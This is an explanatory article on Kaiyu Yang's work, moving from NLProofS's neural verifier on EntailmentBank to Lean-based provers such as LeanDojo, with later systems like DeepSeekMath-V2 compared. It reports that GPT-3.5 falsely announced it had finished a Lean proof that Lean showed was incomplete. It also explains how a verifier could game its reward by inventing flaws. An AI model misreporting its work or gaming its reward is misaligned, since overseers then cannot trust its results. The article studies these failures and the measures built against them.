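Exact matching can't show whether the verifier reduces invented steps, so Yang and colleagues manually judged 100 steps from each of three systems. They found that 43% of the steps from EntailmentWriter were valid, compared with 65% from the stepwise prover without search and 77% from NLProofS. The samples are small, but these results are better evidence for the verifier than the 1.5-point gain in exact matches.

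The proofs are still far from reliable. With 77% of steps valid, and if errors were independent, all the steps in a three-step proof by NLProofS would be valid about 46% of the time (0.77³). The true share would be somewhat higher if errors cluster in the harder problems, as they probably do.

Yang and colleagues worry about invented steps because a proof is supposed to explain an answer. They compare a system that invents steps to a person who looks for excuses to justify a decision. The comparison fits EntailmentBank well, because the hypothesis already contains the answer and the prover has to find support for it. A reader who sees a tidy proof may trust the answer more than the facts warrant. The verifier reduces this risk, but nearly a quarter of the steps the search kept were still invalid.

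### Searching against an imperfect verifier

A search for high scores finds valid steps, but also invalid steps that the verifier wrongly scores highly. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate steps are valid, and the verifier gives high scores to 90% of the valid steps and 10% of the invalid ones. Nine valid and nine invalid steps then get high scores, so half of the high-scoring steps are invalid even though the verifier is right 90% of the time. A longer search creates more chances for such errors.

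Su, Liu and Guo (2025) ran into this problem in *Are LLMs Rigorous Logical Reasoners?* with a different verifier, Vera, a large network that estimates whether a statement is plausible. They randomly swapped premises in EntailmentBank steps, had a network write new conclusions, and kept the steps that Vera scored highly. Three doctoral students checked a sample and judged only 60% of the steps reasonable at a score threshold of 0.9, and 36% at 0.7. A high score therefore did not guarantee a reasonable step, though these candidates were probably worse than those of NLProofS's prover, because random premises often have no sensible conclusion.

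NLProofS may show the same effect. On EntailmentBank, searching with only the verifier's score did worse than not searching, with 29.7% against 31.8%. However, it chose the right supporting facts about as often as the full system, so some of the lost matches may have been valid proofs arranged differently. Averaging in the prover's score offers some protection, because a bad step then needs a high score from the prover as well as the verifier. But the prover can also give a very high score to an invented step that leads straight to the hypothesis.

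More training data would not completely solve the problem, because people don't fully agree on what the verifier should learn. Weir, Sanders and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) that the field has long lacked a clear protocol for deciding when several premises together entail a conclusion.

### Later results on EntailmentBank

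Scores have risen slowly since 2022. *Natural Logic at the Core* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest of the results below, with NLDR. NLDR uses reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out steps and learns from rewards. Its rewards depend on the logical relations between phrases in the premises and the conclusion. SEER (2024) also uses reinforcement learning, but with fixed rewards. ConDec, by Su and colleagues, trains the prover itself to tell good steps from bad ones and needs no verifier or search at test time.

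| System | Year | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetGen | 2022 | 27.7 | 8.6 |
| NLProofS | 2022 | 33.3 | 6.9 |
| SEER | 2024 | 34.7 | 12.9 |
| ConDec | 2025 | 34.7 | 7.1 |
| NLDR | 2025 | 36.5 | 13.2 |

NLDR leads on Task 2 because of the structure of its proofs, but NLProofS picks the right set of supporting facts more often, for 58.8% of the hypotheses compared with NLDR's 51.5%.

A simpler result from Su and colleagues weakens the case for search even more. They trained Flan-T5-large, a version of T5-large with additional training on instructions, to write proofs step by step. Without a verifier or search, it scored 33.5% on Task 2, as good as the full NLProofS. Starting with a somewhat better network raised the score as much as adding the whole search procedure, though Su and colleagues didn't have people check whether Flan-T5-large's steps were as valid.

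General-purpose language models prompted with only a few examples did much worse on exact matching. In October 2022, GPT-3 scored 12.3% on the Task 2 validation set, compared with 37.1% for NLProofS. Su and colleagues later got 22.5% from GPT-4 and 21.9% from o1-preview. Those models are now far out of date, and a model that has seen only a few of the experts' trees has little chance to learn how they prefer to divide up a proof. But training on the benchmark still seems to help. In *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, Gupta (2026) found that a language model trained for the task beat every prompting strategy in the comparison.

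Recent work has also moved away from exact matching. In *Decompose-and-Formalise*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) had five language models write proof trees for EntailmentBank problems and translate each sentence into logic. Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, then checked the steps. It accepted 17% to 23% of the explanations at first, depending on the model, and 69% to 79% after the models repaired the failed steps. These figures aren't comparable with the scores above, because an explanation can pass without resembling the expert's.

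A repair can also make a proof pass by adding a doubtful premise. In an example Quan and colleagues use to illustrate their method, the facts establish that Rosa's father oversees a construction site, and the hypothesis is that he oversees traffic. The system adds the premise that anyone responsible for overseeing a construction site is also responsible for overseeing traffic, and the proof then passes.

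## 2023 to 2026: from trained verifiers to formal proof checking

Yang returned to proof assistants soon after NLProofS. In 2023, as a postdoctoral scholar at Caltech, he and eight co-authors released LeanDojo, open-source tools for proving theorems with language models in Lean, a proof assistant popular among mathematicians. He later became a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, where he works on AI that can reason about mathematics.

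### One project at Princeton

At Princeton, Yang presented formal and natural-language proofs as parts of one project. In his dissertation, *Neurosymbolic Machine Learning for Reasoning*, he tried to combine the precision of symbolic reasoning with the flexibility of neural networks. According to the abstract in Princeton University's announcement of the defence (2022), Yang applies machine learning to symbolic tasks such as theorem proving in Chapter 2. In Chapters 3 and 4, he builds ideas from symbolic reasoning into learning systems so that they generalise better, need less data and are easier to interpret. MetaQNL and NLProofS both fit the description of Chapters 3 and 4, but the announcement names neither, and a sentence parser that Yang and Deng published in 2020 might belong there too.

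Yang stated the connection more directly in the abstract of a talk that February, where he wrote that the core idea of both lines of work was "representing symbolic reasoning as proofs". Mahler (2022) sent out the abstract under the title *Kaiyu Yang will present his Pre FPO* (the FPO is Princeton's thesis defence).

### How LeanDojo proves a theorem

*LeanDojo* (2023), by Yang, Swope and colleagues, describes the tools and ReProver, a prover that uses them. Proofs in Lean consist of tactics, as in Coq. For each goal, ReProver first searches mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, for theorems and definitions that may help. A language model then uses the goal and these premises to write several candidate tactics. Lean runs each one and returns either the new goals or an error, and a search algorithm selects which goal to try next.

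Given ten minutes per theorem, ReProver proved 51.2% of 2,000 test theorems, a version without retrieval proved 47.6%, and GPT-4 proved 29.0%. On a harder test set, in which every human proof uses a premise that no training proof used, the figures fell to 26.3%, 23.2% and 7.4%.

### Three systems compared

| | MetaQNL | NLProofS | LeanDojo's ReProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What writes the steps | A symbolic prover that applies learned rules | A neural network, the stepwise prover | A language model that also receives retrieved premises |
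| What checks them | A proof checker, against the learned rules | The verifier, a second neural network | Lean |
| What a passed check guarantees | The hypothesis follows by the learned rules, which may be unsound | Nothing for certain; the step probably resembles valid ones | The theorem, as written in Lean, follows by Lean's rules |
| Input | English worded much like the training data | English | A theorem written in Lean |

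All three systems build proofs from small steps, search among alternatives, and can use something other than the part that proposed a step to check it. ReProver is closest to NLProofS. In both, a network related to T5 proposes several next steps at a time. ReProver's network has 299 million parameters, less than half as many as the one in NLProofS.

NLProofS searches forward from the supporting facts and returns the highest-scoring proof, even if it is invalid. ReProver searches backward from the theorem and stops when Lean reports that no goals remain or when time runs out. ReProver therefore fails by finding no proof, whereas NLProofS can also fail by returning an invalid proof that looks complete.

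A trial with ChatGPT illustrates the difference. Yang and colleagues connected it to Lean and asked it to prove that a + b + c = a + c + b. The GPT-3.5 version made several rewrites that brought it back to the original goal, then announced that it had proved the theorem. Lean's response showed that the proof was unfinished. (The GPT-4 version did find a proof.)

Lean also accepts any valid proof, whereas EntailmentBank's scoring requires a match with the expert's tree. But tools that run proofs through Lean can still reject valid ones. An earlier tool rejected 21.1% of correct human proofs because of small errors in how it set up their environment, and LeanDojo cut this to 1.4%.

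The other big change was retrieval. NLProofS takes in all the supporting facts at once, about 25 sentences at most. A typical theorem in Lean can draw on about 33,000 premises, so ReProver has to select some, and it selects again for every new goal. Its top ten include only 38% of the premises that the human proof uses at that point. Missing a premise does less damage in ReProver than in EntailmentBank's Task 3, because the language model has memorized some premises from training, and another proof may not need the missing one.

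### A turn or a return?

These similarities suggest that MetaQNL and NLProofS foreshadowed LeanDojo, and there is some evidence for this. Yang and Deng compared MetaQNL to Metamath, a formal system, and in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), Yang, Poesia and colleagues list NLProofS among the systems that brought proof search, an idea from formal reasoning, into natural language. But both comparisons are about applying formal ideas to English, so they don't show that the work in English led to the later work on formal proofs.

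The order of events also counts against the claim. In the 2019 Coq work, a neural network already wrote tactics and a proof assistant executed them, so LeanDojo partly continued work Yang had begun before MetaQNL or NLProofS. LeanDojo's 110 references include the Coq paper but neither MetaQNL nor NLProofS. The 2024 paper, which has 290 references, cites NLProofS in three places but does not cite MetaQNL.

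A concern about invented steps connects the papers. In *LeanDojo*, Yang and colleagues recommend theorem proving as a task with "no room for the model to hallucinate". Neither later paper gives the invalid steps in NLProofS's proofs as a reason for Yang's move to Lean, though one might infer it. The best-supported reading is that Yang kept the idea of reasoning as proof and returned to formal proofs, which a program can check.

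### The case for formal checking

In the 2024 position paper, Yang and six co-authors argue that AI cannot master advanced mathematics without formal systems. A shorter version appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025, and a separate article followed in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2026.

Yang and colleagues see two obstacles to what they call the informal approach, which trains language models on mathematical text. First, training data is scarce at the research frontier, though solved problems are plentiful in school mathematics. Second, advanced work is hard to check, because a program can compare a final number with the right answer but most advanced problems ask for a proof. They point out that none of the Millennium Prize Problems has a number as its solution.

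A proof assistant helps with both, because it checks every proof and each accepted proof can become training data. DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, turned about one million informal problems into 100 million formal statements and learned from the proofs it found. In 2024 it reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the gains from this kind of training tend to shrink after a few rounds, and Yang and his co-authors call sustaining them an open problem.

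They want to keep informal reasoning alongside formal reasoning. An informal proof can supply the plan for a formal one. In Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a language model writes a rough proof in ordinary language, turns it into a formal outline, and leaves the gaps for an automatic prover. Informal reasoning also covers problems that nobody can fully formalise, such as planning a trip, which takes both mathematics and common sense.

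For such problems they propose a scale of "verified reasoning in natural language". At Level 0, a model reasons without any check. At Level 1, a neural network checks the steps, and NLProofS is one of their examples. At Level 3, a model would move between English and Lean, formalising only the parts that benefit from it. They knew of no system that did this. They conclude that trained verifiers, including Yang's own, made answers more accurate and more faithful but could not guarantee valid reasoning.

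### Translating a statement faithfully

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the English original. For example, a problem might ask for a proof that among any six whole numbers, two different members of the list differ by a multiple of 5. If the translation leaves out "two different members", Lean will accept a proof that compares a number with itself, since the difference is zero, which is a multiple of 5.

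Yang and Deng avoided this problem in 2021 by designing MetaQNL to work without a semantic parser, but it returns with formal checking. In a 2022 experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, a language model correctly formalised only about 30% of competition-level statements. The same model translated over 70% of harder, undergraduate-level statements from formal language into English.

Translation quality is also hard to measure. Standard automatic measures agree poorly with human judgement because two correct translations can look quite different, two similar ones can have opposite meanings, and a translation that Lean accepts as well-formed may still be wrong. One possible remedy is to have an automatic prover test whether a translation is logically equivalent to one that people trust.

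Even careful mathematical writing can be ambiguous. In 2024, Yang, Logan Murphy and others formalised the first book of Euclid's *Elements* in Lean by hand, and Yang notes that they found ambiguities in Euclid's text in the process. People leave much more unsaid in everyday English. Before Lean could check the solar proof, someone would have to decide what "a kind of" means and write down all the common sense the proof relies on.

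### Verifiers for proofs in prose

At the end of 2024, Yang and colleagues considered it an open question whether anyone could check proofs rigorously without a formal system. The informal approach made rapid progress on this in 2025. That summer, a version of DeepMind's Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad with solutions written entirely in natural language. In November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that did the same and published its training method.

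Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, start with a verifier, as in NLProofS, but theirs is a large language model that reads a whole proof. It lists the problems it finds and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. The training data are proofs that mathematicians scored on the same scale. If the mathematicians' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns a reward of

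> 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaw, much as NLProofS's prover could reach the right conclusion through invalid steps. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by its rating. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate.

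They then trained a model to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. The model also grades its own proof, and about a quarter of its reward depends on the accuracy of that grade. For the hardest problems, a search starts with 64 proofs. The verifier reads each one 64 times, and the model revises the most promising proofs to address the criticisms. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 readings or after 16 rounds.

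The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier being right.

Searching for proofs that a verifier scores highly carries the same risk as in NLProofS, and training against the verifier increases that risk. Repeated readings help when the verifier misses an error only some of the time. If each reading independently has a 50% chance of missing an error, the chance that all 64 miss it is almost zero. But if the verifier has never learned to recognise that kind of error, 64 readings are no better than one. Shao and colleagues partly address this by retraining the verifier on new proofs that are hard to judge. In their contest tests, the problems that the system fully solved had proofs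 that passed every reading, which is good evidence that the method works at this level.

Formal proofs did equally well at that Olympiad. Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems.

### Formal proofs since 2025

Nanjing University's *Recent Research Progress* (2026) describes Numina-Lean-Agent, which pairs the coding agent Claude Code with Lean and solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition. DeepSeek's model took a different year's exam, so the two scores can't be used to rank the methods. In another project, which came to 14,000 lines of Lean code, researchers had Claude Code write proofs about an algorithm. Claude Code succeeded on 87% of 189 tasks, and about 16% needed human help.

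Contest scores are weak evidence of how well a prover will do on long projects. In their 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues warned that benchmarks, including LeanDojo's, often fail to measure how a prover performs on new and evolving projects, such as the formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Fermat's Last Theorem suits formal checking very well. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2, and a mathematician can quickly confirm that a one-line formal statement means the same thing. Lean or a similar program can then check the long proof. But with a school science question, the proof is short and most of the difficulty is in the translation into formal language.

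Yang's own later work has stayed mostly with Lean. He and Danqi Chen, his co-author on NLProofS, both worked on *Goedel-Prover* (2025) and *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025). These projects, led by others, produced openly available language models that write Lean proofs. The first relied on 1.64 million formal statements that a program had translated from informal ones. The second proved 88.1% of the theorems in MiniF2F, a set of olympiad-style problems, with 32 attempts at each, and 90.4% when it could revise its proofs using Lean's error messages. In 2023, ReProver proved 26.5% with a single attempt per theorem and a much smaller network. Development of the tools has continued with the library *LeanDojo-v2* (2026).

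Formal proofs can be hard to read, which matters if a proof is also supposed to explain something, as in NLProofS. In 2025, Yang and four colleagues introduced ProofOptimizer, which shortens machine-written Lean proofs while keeping them correct. Yang describes the original proofs as often "excessively long and opaque". ProofOptimizer cut their length by up to 87% on MiniF2F and up to 57% on a set of Putnam problems.
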